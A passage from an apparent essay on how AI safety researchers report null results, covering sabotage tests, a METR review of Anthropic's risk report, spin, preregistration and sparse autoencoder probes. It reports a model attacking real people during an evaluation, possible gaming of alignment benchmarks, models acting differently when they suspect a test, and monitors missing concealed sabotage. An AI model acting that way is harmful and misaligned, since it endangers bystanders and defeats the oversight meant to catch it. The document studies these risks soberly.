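| Assumption about the 300 tasks | Tasks that still count | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness has no effect on sabotage | 300 | 1% |
| The 43% in which awareness shaped a choice are worthless | 171 | 1.7% |
| The 96% in which the model considered a test are worthless | 12 | 22% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since a model can wonder whether it is being tested and still behave as usual. But the limit varies more than twentyfold depending on how awareness changes behaviour, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of that effect for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic does measure how common awareness is and acknowledges that it lowers confidence in the results, but readers can't tell from its frequency alone which row applies.

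Even 22% is not a firm ceiling, because models can be aware of a test without mentioning it and the 12 remaining tasks may be unusual in other ways. Mowshowitz makes the more basic point that awareness would undermine a test much more if the model were dangerous. Measurements of how awareness affects an apparently harmless model may therefore be a poor guide to s, the detection rate for a model that would do harm.

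Researchers can estimate the effect by comparing how a model behaves when it appears to suspect a test with how it behaves when it does not. If nobody has seen any sabotage, both rates will be zero, so researchers need to compare rates of a milder fault that does occur, such as claiming to have finished work that the model skipped. The comparison is still imperfect, because the scenarios that look most like tests are often also the most extreme.

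A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens bad results much less than clean ones. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid, and it frequently attacked even when, asked directly, it said that an attack in that situation would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because believing that a situation is simulated excuses bad behaviour only if the model would have stopped on learning that it was real.

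A falling rate of bad behaviour raises the same difficulty as a rate of zero. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of the evaluation. The test scores alone can't settle this, because either could produce the improvement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly worries that training may have taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

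The imaginary team could report its result like this:

> In 300 simulated coding tasks (60 scenarios, five runs each), our monitor flagged no sabotage. It caught 8 of the 40 cases of sabotage we planted. If the runs are independent, sabotage could still occur in up to about 10% of such tasks. If the scenario largely determines the behaviour, this upper limit is much higher. In 210 runs, the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and we do not know how this affected its behaviour. The result does not put an upper limit on the rate of sabotage in real codebases.

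This statement is much less reassuring than "we found no evidence of sabotage", but a reader can tell from it which part of the test to improve. Better detection and more scenarios would both help, while repeating the same 60 scenarios would add little.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report draws on many kinds of evidence to rate the catastrophic risk from misalignment as low for the models the company had on 15 July 2026, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Its central premise is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that is, to be good at concealing what they are doing. If so, serious misalignment would probably have come to light, and finding none in the tests and logs is good evidence that there is none. In terms of the formula, Anthropic is claiming that s is high.

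Anthropic adds that harm from the misalignment it knows about is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. According to Mowshowitz, these claims together imply a very low risk, but Anthropic chose "low" as a precaution because it had become more uncertain. Anthropic also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common and covert capabilities stronger than it believes, and that capabilities or behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

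The weak point is that much of the evidence for poor concealment comes from evaluations, which a model good at concealment could distort. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about concealment did. It also relies on experience with earlier models. This makes the argument less circular, but that experience is a poor guide if abilities can increase suddenly between models. Mowshowitz also questions whether the company would notice a problem, since it found the first three cybersecurity incidents only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. The incidents were in effect an accidental positive control for Anthropic's routine monitoring, which had missed them.

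Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

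Anthropic and METR therefore agree on the word "low", but a reader should react to later news differently depending on whose reasons they accept. Anthropic breaks risk down into how likely misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how much of that harm would go unprevented. A simplified version with two factors and invented numbers is enough to show the difference:

| | Low risk because the model is probably aligned | Low risk because the model is not very capable |
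|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerously misaligned | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it were | 50% | 5% |
| Risk | 1% | 1% |
| Risk if a new model raises the second chance to 50% | 1% | 10% |
| Risk if evidence of missed misalignment raises the first chance to 20% | 10% | 1% |

A reader persuaded by the first column needn't worry about a more capable model if its training is similar, but should be alarmed to learn that the tests miss things. A reader persuaded by the second can't keep relying on the verdict as capabilities grow. METR's reasons are closer to the second column, so its agreement about the July models gives little reassurance about Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic's reasons come from both columns, because its premise about concealment is also a claim about limited capabilities and needs fresh evidence for each new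 model.

METR's agreement is also weaker confirmation than a full audit would have been. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that appeared only in that version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers of the public report should lower their estimate of s. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The review's criticisms are more credible because Anthropic could have blocked them, but readers should be warier of a favourable review published under the same terms.

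Short summaries tend to omit the reasons for a finding. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers METR's review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading is accurate and includes METR's reservation about the methodology, but it omits the models' limited capabilities, which determine how long the verdict holds. A heading that included them would not be much longer, for example "METR thinks the risk was low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough".

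In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about the danger of AI systems automating AI research, this time with much more access to internal data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

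## Why null results are discounted, misquoted or left unpublished

Other researchers may think less of a study because its result is null, even when the team reports that result with its interval, detection rate and every caveat. A team that expects this reaction may present the null result as a partial success or never write it up.

### The null result penalty

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, measured how economists react to null results by asking 480 of them to judge short descriptions of studies. One description covered a trial in which half of 1,188 high school graduates from disadvantaged households received $8,000 towards college. Some economists read that the money had raised the share who completed a degree by 6.6 percentage points, from a base of 17%, while others read that it had raised the share by 1.1 points. The standard error was 2.9 points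 in both versions, so only the larger effect was statistically significant. Each economist judged four studies and saw a randomly chosen version of each.

The economists judged the null versions 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published in a named journal (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.2), a relative drop of about a quarter. They also rated the null studies 0.37 standard deviations lower for quality and 0.33 lower for importance, and expected other researchers to be even harsher. Journal editors and PhD students applied similar penalties, so inexperience doesn't explain the difference.

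Some preference for the significant version is defensible. An estimate of 1.1 points with a standard error of 2.9 has a 95% confidence interval from −4.6 to +6.8, so it doesn't rule out the 6.6 points in the other version. Some of the economists also saw a forecast of 5.7 points, supposedly from experts. The null estimate is about 3 times as likely if there is no effect as if the effect is 5.7 points, while the significant estimate is about 13 times as likely if the effect is 5.7 points as if there is none. An editor who wants to publish the study that should change readers' minds most would therefore choose the significant one.

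That argument doesn't justify the ratings in a follow-up experiment, where Chopra and colleagues asked 95 PhD students and early-career researchers how precisely each study had estimated its result. The participants rated the null studies 1.27 standard deviations lower for precision, although the standard errors were identical. This is a mistake, and it probably accounts for part of the penalty.

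When experts had predicted a large effect, the economists rated a null result a further 6.3 points less publishable (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 11.4), while a forecast of no effect made no detectable difference. A null result that contradicts the experts is usually more useful than one that confirms their forecast. If AI safety researchers react as these economists did, a team that shows a popular safeguard doesn't work will face the heaviest penalty.

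Chopra and colleagues doubt that the economists were reasonably inferring hidden flaws from a null result. Part of their evidence is that a forecast of a large effect did not significantly change the quality ratings of null studies. But that finding is inconclusive, because the interval for the change runs from −0.41 to +0.24 standard deviations, wide enough to include a change as large as the whole quality penalty.

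The quality penalty was also 0.34 standard deviations larger when the economists saw a p-value instead of a standard error (p = 0.005). The publishability penalty was 3.7 points larger, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.092). Reporting a standard error or an interval takes authors no extra work and helps readers in other ways, so it is worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the publishability penalty.

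Only 3.4% of the invited economists took part, the studies were hypothetical, and participants predicted journals' decisions rather than making them. But real journals show a similar pattern. Chopra and colleagues cite work by Abel Brodeur and others, who found too many published p-values just below 0.05 and too few between 0.10 and 0.25. A later study by Brodeur's group found the same bunching in initial submissions, so part of the filtering happens before peer review.

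### Spin

Medical researchers use the word *spin* for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. It need not be deliberate. In *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026), 25 of 71 trials contained some. Most often the authors had described a non-significant finding in optimistic language, for example as "encouraging" or as a "trend toward improvement". (The summary of the novice biology trial that reported a "positive trend" used the same device.)

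The best-known experiment on spin is a trial called SPIIN. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports that 300 clinicians each read the abstract of a cancer trial whose main result was not statistically significant, written either with or without spin. According to *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (2017), on a scale from 0 to 10, readers of the spun abstracts rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35) and the trial 0.59 points less rigorous. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the study but been influenced by the spin anyway.

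*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of these abstracts, which compares two treatments in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The disease progressed at a rate about 8% lower on treatment A (hazard ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). The original abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B, while the version without spin concluded that A "was not more effective".

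The trial established neither that treatment A was as good as B nor that it was no better, because A could have cut the rate of progression by 26% or raised it by 14%. The people who removed the spin replaced an overstatement with a null result presented as proof of no benefit. An accurate abstract would have said that the trial found no clear difference and given the range. The 0.71 points therefore measure the difference between two wordings, and the plainer one wasn't a neutral standard, at least in this example.

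Spin in the news had larger effects. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, showed 900 patients and carers news stories about drug studies. Those who read the version with spin rated the treatment 1.7 to 2.3 points more likely to help, again out of 10. But the researchers had added warnings to the version without spin, such as that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for use in patients. The trials can't separate the effect of removing spin from the effect of adding warnings.

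Doctors in Japan did better in an experiment by Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*. Each of 567 primary care doctors read an abstract whose conclusion was either sound or overstated. The researchers made sure that every abstract reported the main outcome properly. They concluded that the doctors judged the abstracts well in both cases. This is some evidence that a clear main result protects readers from an overstated conclusion, although the doctors rated how valid the conclusion was, not how well the treatment worked.

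Of the 286 doctors who read an overstated conclusion, 127 rated its validity at least 5 out of 10. Doctors who had led clinical research were misled less often, but much of this was because they were more sceptical in general. When the conclusion was sound, 47 of 94 (50%) rated it 5 or more, compared with 112 of 187 doctors (60%) without that experience. A field of experienced researchers may therefore resist spin but still undervalue honest reports.

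Many people now get research findings from a language model's summary. Yun and colleagues gave the SPIIN abstracts to 22 models from 2024 and earlier, and spin swayed all of them more than it had swayed the clinicians. The spin also carried over into the plain-language summaries that the models wrote. Three models that read only those summaries rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial when the original abstract had contained spin. The gap depended mainly on which model did the rating, so it's hard to say how much the summaries would have swayed a person.

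The models could often recognise spin when asked about it directly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly. But when asked only to rate the treatment, even models that detected spin well were swayed by it more than clinicians were. Yun and colleagues found that suitable prompting reduced the effect. Someone who wants a summary of a null result could add a sentence asking the model to look for spin first, though current models may not need the reminder.

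### A null result about corrections

In 2023 Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin published a meta-analysis, which combined the results of many experiments on correcting false claims about science. They wrote in the abstract that "attempts to debunk science-relevant misinformation were, on average, not successful". After they fixed some coding errors, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations (d = 0.11, p = .142). This null result was surprising because *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis they both worked on, had found that corrections of false claims in general have large effects.

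Experiments measure how far a correction lowers belief, how much false belief remains afterwards, or both. The explanation is that Chan and Albarracin averaged these two measures together, counting the reduction in belief as positive and the remaining false belief as negative.

Suppose belief in a false claim starts at 20 on a 100-point scale and rises to 60 when people read it. These are the possible outcomes after a correction:

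| Belief after the correction | Fall in belief | Remainder, counted as negative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (the correction did nothing) | 0 | −40 | −20 |
| 50 | +10 | −30 | −10 |
| 40 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| 20 (the correction worked completely) | +40 | 0 | +20 |

An average of zero means that the correction removed half of the claim's influence. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) compares this to a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost gives zero, even though the diet had an effect.

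Simmons separated the two kinds of result in Chan and Albarracin's data and found that beliefs fell by 0.48 standard deviations after correction, while 0.39 remained. Chan and Albarracin's corrected article uses a different statistical model and puts the fall at 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). By either estimate, corrections clearly reduced but did not eliminate belief in false scientific claims, as is usually the case.

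The pooled average also depends on which experiments people run. With Simmons's two figures, the average would be about +0.26 if three-quarters of the results measured the fall in belief, and about −0.17 if a quarter did. The conclusion in the abstract could therefore change from success to failure even if corrections worked just as well.

Butler and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in the journal that had published the meta-analysis, blaming the null result on "inappropriate pooling". Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the pooling in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They had preregistered a study of what makes corrections work better or worse, not of the average effect, and wanted as many results as possible for it. Only 28% of the experiments had measured both how far belief fell and how much remained, so using only those would have excluded most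 of the data. They also point out that meta-analyses routinely combine different measures, and that debunking a claim normally means demolishing it, not just weakening it.

The need for data is a good reason to include both kinds of experiment, but not to summarise them in one number, especially one that people will misunderstand. Even Chan and Albarracin misleadingly write that a negative value would signal backfiring. In the table above, a correction that lowers belief from 60 to 50 scores −10, although it has helped a little.

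Chan and Albarracin's other argument concerns missing studies. The published results looked lopsided, which they interpret as a sign that each group of researchers leaves its own null results unpublished. Researchers who study corrections would tend not to publish corrections that failed, and those who study lingering beliefs would tend not to publish cases in which little lingered. The pooled results looked more symmetrical, which Chan and Albarracin take as a sign of better data. But pooling two opposite biases can also produce symmetrical results, and the average is then right only if the biases happen to cancel.

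In *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) reproduced the main results from the original data and code, but found that the originally null effect became statistically significant under different meta-analytic methods. Simmons advises against citing any of these meta-analytic averages, including his own, because the underlying experiments differ so much.

Researchers disagree about how much harm the abstract did. Butler and colleagues examined 52 papers that cited the meta-analysis and judged that 18 (35%) used it as evidence that corrections don't work. Chan and Albarracin checked the same papers and agreed that only 6 (12%) did. They rejected most of the others because those papers had referred not to the correction effect but to the "debunking effect", which really was non-significant.

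One of the papers they cleared in this way states that debunking false information is "ineffective on average". Its author reported the abstract faithfully, so it is fair not to call this a misquotation, but almost anyone who reads that sentence will wrongly conclude that corrections don't work. Six is a reasonable count of authors who misdescribed the finding, but closer to 18 papers will mislead their readers. The dispute even extends to a chapter that Albarracin co-wrote, which says that the effect of the correction "did not achieve statistical significance", although this is true only of the pooled figure.

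An abstract should therefore say what a score of zero would mean, particularly when the measure is unusual. If it combines two quantities, it should report them separately as well. Chan and Albarracin could have written:

Corrections reduced belief in false scientific claims by 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50), but about as much false belief remained as they removed.

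That is hardly longer than the original sentence, and someone who copies it will not mislead anybody. The same mistake is possible in AI safety. A training method that halves a model's rate of deception reduces a serious problem without solving it, and "on average, not successful" describes neither the improvement nor the deception that remains.

### Deciding before the results are known

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. This makes it harder to switch to whichever outcome looks best, and it shows readers which analyses were added later. It also protects unwelcome results from suspicion. If the team with the imaginary lie detector had registered its plan to match answers for length, readers would have little reason to suspect it of searching for a control that made the probe fail.

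Preregistration fixes the analysis but not how authors describe the results. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* looked at acupuncture trials with non-significant main results. Spin appeared in the conclusions of 13 of the 27 trials registered in advance (48%) and 17 of the 26 never registered (65%). The 17-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +44, so it could easily be chance. Researchers who register may also be more careful to begin with. Still, registration does not guarantee that a trial is reported without spin, since about half of the registered trials had spin in their conclusions.

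Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that AI research should adopt preregistration, but note that AI publication venues do not require it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few papers compared with the main conference. Researchers in other fields who have preregistered their work report longer projects and more stress, though on balance they recommend preregistration.

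A *registered report* goes further. Reviewers assess the question and the method, and the journal accepts the paper before anyone knows the results. Chopra and colleagues recommend this kind of review because reviewers can't penalise a null result they haven't seen. Reviewers can also find flaws while there is still time to fix them. For example, a good reviewer might have asked the lie-detector team whether the lies in its dataset were longer than the honest answers.

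Registered reports suit some kinds of safety research better than others. A large trial with human participants, such as the one that tested whether AI models help novices in the laboratory, already needs a detailed plan. Exploratory work on a model's internal activity often doesn't begin with a hypothesis, and a model may be out of date by the time reviewers have approved the plan. Readers may also still discount a null result, as the economists did, even if a journal accepted the study before the result was known.

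### Venues for failures and critiques

Researchers can also create venues for null and negative results. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (natural language processing) announced its seventh meeting for October 2026. Its organisers ask for failed methods that many practitioners would think reasonable to try, preferably with an explanation of the failure, and for simple baselines that work "suspiciously well". A finding that answer length alone scores almost as high as a lie detector would qualify.

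For 2026, the organisers also planned to ask authors to nominate the paper that reported the original positive result, so that both papers could be discussed together. This is a sensible way to reach readers who believe the original claim, because people who rely on a method rarely look for a workshop on failures. Other areas of computing are trying similar events, such as ACM SIGCOMM's *ACM Workshop on Negative Results in Network Measurements (NetNeg)*, held in August 2026.

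Fewer people pay attention to a separate venue. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a critique in the online journal Distill, which has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. They propose that the major machine learning conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track with the same standing as their other papers. Researchers could submit critiques of their own work as well as other people's, and a criticised paper's authors would take part in the review.

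The main argument is that machine learning conferences, which publish most of the field's important work, have no good way to correct it. A journal can retract a paper or attach a correction, but the largest conferences generally have no editorial board that could do either. They leave withdrawal to the authors, who seldom choose it. Critics therefore turn to blogs and social media, where no independent expert checks their claims and the person with more followers may win the argument.

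Some critics never write a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had beaten a standard one only because the new algorithm's inventors had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher thought the field would not value a paper about this and reported it only on Twitter. They also describe a 2014 paper on representing documents as vectors that has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced. Readers have to piece this together from comments across the internet.

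Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely on anecdotes and personal experience because little systematic evidence exists. They were also the critics in several of the disputes they use as examples. The cases show that the problem occurs but not how common it is. They also don't show whether a new track would help, so the pilot included in the proposal is sensible.

In a narrower step, NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* has since made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running programme for checking published results, an official track of the December 2026 conference. The track is open to failed reproductions as well as successful ones. Authors present their work alongside the other papers, but a separate journal, TMLR, reviews and publishes it, so it does not appear in the conference proceedings.

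The track also covers only claims published since 2025, which would exclude the 2014 paper, and it requires reproducibility to be the central focus. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a broader name because some misleading papers are reproducible. Their example is research predicting that AI models will rapidly degrade as they train on other models' output. The prediction holds if each new model trains only on text from the previous one, but later work found little or no degradation when the training data also included real text.

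A second change partly fills that gap. NeurIPS invited negative results and critical analyses for its 2026 track on evaluations and datasets, and it publishes the accepted papers in its main proceedings. The track should suit much safety research, such as a paper showing that a test for deception measures something else. A critique of how someone interpreted a training method would still have no obvious venue.

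### A reporting rule for safety research

Navaie's Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA), published in July 2026, would require researchers to report failures and null results alongside successes, and to specify their main outcomes in advance. Its eight principles cover matters such as transparency, independent verification and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).

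Assessors score each rule from 0 to 2. On this rule, a paper scores 2 if it reports its failures, gives enough detail for others to challenge the results, and either specified its main outcomes beforehand or explains why it chose them later. It scores 1 if it mentions some limitations but doesn't commit to full reporting. The requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher. Early exploratory work only has to label its conjectures, record its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. Research that steers the field's agenda must report its null results, and claims used to justify releasing a model must satisfy the whole code.

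The rule is hard to apply because assessors see only the paper and the material it links to. If a paper reports no failures, they can't tell whether the team hid some or had none. Navaie tells assessors to give the lower score when the evidence is unclear, which encourages authors to be explicit but will sometimes penalize an honest team whose experiments all worked. Registering a public plan in advance would largely solve this, because anyone could compare the experiments a team planned with the ones it reported.

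Navaie also ran a pilot to measure current practice, in which one of ten alignment papers met the standard for complete reporting. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 40.4%, so complete reporting could be very rare or as common as two papers in five. Navaie scored the papers alone, and a different decision about a single paper would have changed the estimate from 10% to 0% or 20%.

None of the ten papers cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie puts the upper limit on the share of papers with such a check at 27.8%, and concludes more firmly here that these checks "cannot be common". That holds only if the ten papers are typical of the field and were scored correctly, and even then more than a quarter of papers could have had one. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations in some substance. Alignment researchers seem willing to say what their studies can't show,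 which is easier than describing their failed experiments.

A separate exercise applied the full code to eight influential papers, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI. All eight scored 0 on the principle that contains the reporting rule, but that principle also covers conflicts of interest and procedures for correcting errors, so the scores don't show that anyone hid a null result. Navaie chose the papers as illustrations rather than at random, and a second person scored only three of them. The exercise also had no positive control, such as a paper known to report everything, so we can't tell whether the zeros reflect the papers or a standard that hardly any paper could meet.

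Navaie acknowledges most of this, calling the pilot indicative and the code a proposal that nobody has yet shown to improve research. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two independent scorers, is under way. If it also finds that 10% of papers report fully, the interval will narrow to roughly 3% to 26%, which would be enough to conclude that most alignment papers fall short of the standard.

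A company that publishes its failures while its competitors publish only successes will look worse than they do, besides facing the usual consequences of admitting error. Navaie therefore doesn't expect companies to adopt the code one at a time, and suggests that conferences require compliance for acceptance, that regulators write similar requirements into their codes of practice, and that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. The funding would probably be the quickest to arrange, since a single funder can start without waiting for anyone else. It would also pay for the kind of work that the researcher with the badly tuned algorithm decided wasn't worth writing up.

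## Reporting that a safety method did not work

Researchers can mistake a useless method for a good one if they tune the baseline badly. They can just as easily dismiss a good method because they implemented it badly or tried it on an unsuitable task. If they report only that "we tried it and it didn't work", readers can't tell why it failed.

### Four claims about a failure

Suppose a team trains a model on thousands of honest answers, and afterwards the model lies as often as before. The team could make any of four claims about its method, each of which needs more evidence than the one above it:

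| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This run failed | The result and the settings that produced it |
| This implementation fails | Repeated runs with different settings, and a check that the code works on an easy case |
| The method fails on this task | Several good implementations, and a tuned baseline that succeeds on the same data |
| The method is a poor bet in general | Failures on several tasks where it should have had an advantage, preferably found by separate teams |

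Teams often have evidence for only a weak claim but write as if they had established a stronger one. Redwood Research avoided this after a disappointing project. It said that poor choices in training could explain the failure, so it had not demonstrated a negative result.

If a tuned baseline (a standard method, set up with care) succeeds, the task is possible, and the team can't blame the data for the safety method's failure. But the team has to put similar effort into both methods, or the comparison will only show which one got more effort.

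Failure on one task is weak evidence about a method in general. As a rough calculation, suppose a method would beat the alternatives on a third of the tasks that matter, which would make it well worth having. It would still lose on any given task two times in three. One loss therefore multiplies the odds that the method is this useful, as opposed to never winning, by only 2/3. Four losses on unrelated tasks would multiply them by (2/3)⁴, or about 0.2. The four losses would count for less if the tasks were similar or the teams testing the method shared tools.

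Whether a method is worth pursuing also depends on the resources it requires and what else the researchers could work on. A reader may accept all of a team's results and still reasonably disagree with its decision to stop, so a report should present the results separately from that decision.

### What sparse autoencoders were meant to do

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good test of this scheme, because several teams have reported that they failed at something.

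As a language model reads, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, its internal activity. The individual neurons that produce this activity often respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own direction, which is a pattern across many neurons. An SAE tries to recover these directions in two steps:

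- z = σ(x·W₁ + b₁)
- x̂ = z·W₂ + b₂

Here x is the model's activity and z is a much longer list of feature strengths, most of which the function σ sets to zero. The second step uses the remaining features to rebuild the activity as x̂. Training adjusts the weights (W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂) to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features in use)

so the SAE has to rebuild the activity accurately from only a few features. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, x has about 3,500 numbers. One of its SAEs has about a million features and uses around 200 of them at a time.

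The SAE is trained without a list of concepts to look for, so researchers read the text that activates a feature and work out what it represents. The most ambitious hope was that SAEs would produce a complete and accurate catalogue of a model's concepts, which people could search for signs of deception. A more modest hope was that they would sometimes reveal things nobody had thought to look for. It is hard to check whether SAEs fulfill either hope, because no one has a list of the concepts a model really uses.

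### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They had put a lot of work into SAEs, and reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already be useful for something. They tested this on the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals.

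The researchers compared two kinds of detector on the activations of Gemma 2 9B: an ordinary linear probe, which can use all of the activations, and a probe that uses only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They didn't expect the SAE-based probe to do better on familiar data. But they thought that relying on a few meaningful features would make it less likely to pick up accidental patterns, and so better at handling unfamiliar jailbreaks.

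The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set 1,014 and the unfamiliar test 3,850. The training data included four jailbreaks, one of them a prompt to play a cocky genius. The unfamiliar test used two other jailbreaks and drew on different datasets. Both also contained harmless requests about harmful text, such as counting its words or repeating it in capitals, so a detector couldn't succeed just by detecting violent language.

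The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar test. Single SAE features could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar test, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The team then tested whether the SAEs' training data explained the poor result. The SAEs had been trained on ordinary text, not conversations, so they might have missed concepts that matter mostly in chat. The team trained new SAEs on chat data from scratch and also fine-tuned the old ones on it, with several variations. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and the variations made little difference.

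This supports the claim that SAE-based probes do worse on this task, not just that one set of SAEs was poor. It doesn't fully establish the claim, because retraining ruled out only one likely flaw and all the probing results come from a single model. The linear probe also scored 0.999, which left no room for SAEs to do usefully better. Smith and colleagues would have been encouraged by a close second place, but it is hard to show that SAEs add anything on a task this easy for the linear probe.

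### How the team limited its claim

Smith and colleagues reported one success alongside the failure. While they were preparing the data, an SAE feature for question marks separated harmful requests from harmless ones very well, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. They fixed this and similar flaws before the comparison. The fixes also helped the linear probes, and the team acknowledged that this tilted the result against SAEs and that simpler methods might have found the same flaws.

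The researchers called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They changed their minds because other projects had also found SAEs disappointing for probing, steering a model's behaviour and removing dangerous knowledge, and because successes with proper baselines were rare and mostly in contrived settings. Results from several projects and uses are the right kind of evidence for a claim about the method in general.

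They presented their change of priorities as a decision, separate from the data. For the moment, they would spend less time on fundamental research on SAEs but keep using them as a tool. They said that significant progress on the method's core problems, among other things, might lead them to return to that research. They also said that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but labelled this view as speculation.

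The team also didn't claim to know why the probes had failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts, or the SAEs might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Accidental patterns might also have features as clear as those for the real signal. Only some of these explanations would count against SAEs in principle, and the team guessed that several applied.

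The title is less careful than the text because it puts the results and the decision side by side, which may lead readers to assume that the experiment caused the decision. Neel Nanda, a co-author, later said it was awkward to convey an overall change of mind together with research that was only one reason for it. Two posts might have been clearer, although the one about priorities would probably have had far more readers.

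### From "absolutely something" to "substantially more negative"

Another project that influenced DeepMind initially reported positive results. After a two-week research sprint, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels published a post called *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!* On more than 60 datasets, they found that SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. When they corrupted 30% of the training labels, SAE probes beat the baselines on more than 40% of datasets. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

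A win rate like this is hard to interpret, because practitioners don't know in advance which method will win. With little data, SAE probes won by the largest margins but also lost by the largest margins. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore measured what SAEs would add for someone who has to choose:

1. Train five standard methods, pick the one that does best on validation data, and record its score on separate test data.
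2. Add SAE probes to the candidates and pick again.
3. Compare the two test scores.

The researchers did this on 113 datasets. With plenty of data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of them, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes did not improve the average score when data were scarce or one class was rare. Validation scores would be misleading for corrupted labels and unfamiliar test data, so in those cases the researchers compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, the standard linear probe. The SAE probes did worse on average. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French.

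The most instructive result came from strengthening the baseline. SAE probes that used only the last word or part-word of each text beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the researchers let the probes use the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that could also use the whole text. Without that baseline, they could have reported a ninefold improvement.

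The findings they had been most excited about came from SAE features, which had revealed that many labels in a well-known grammar dataset looked wrong and that, in another dataset, AI-written text ended with a full stop more often than human text did. Ordinary probes turned out to reveal both problems also, though the SAEs made them easier to spot.

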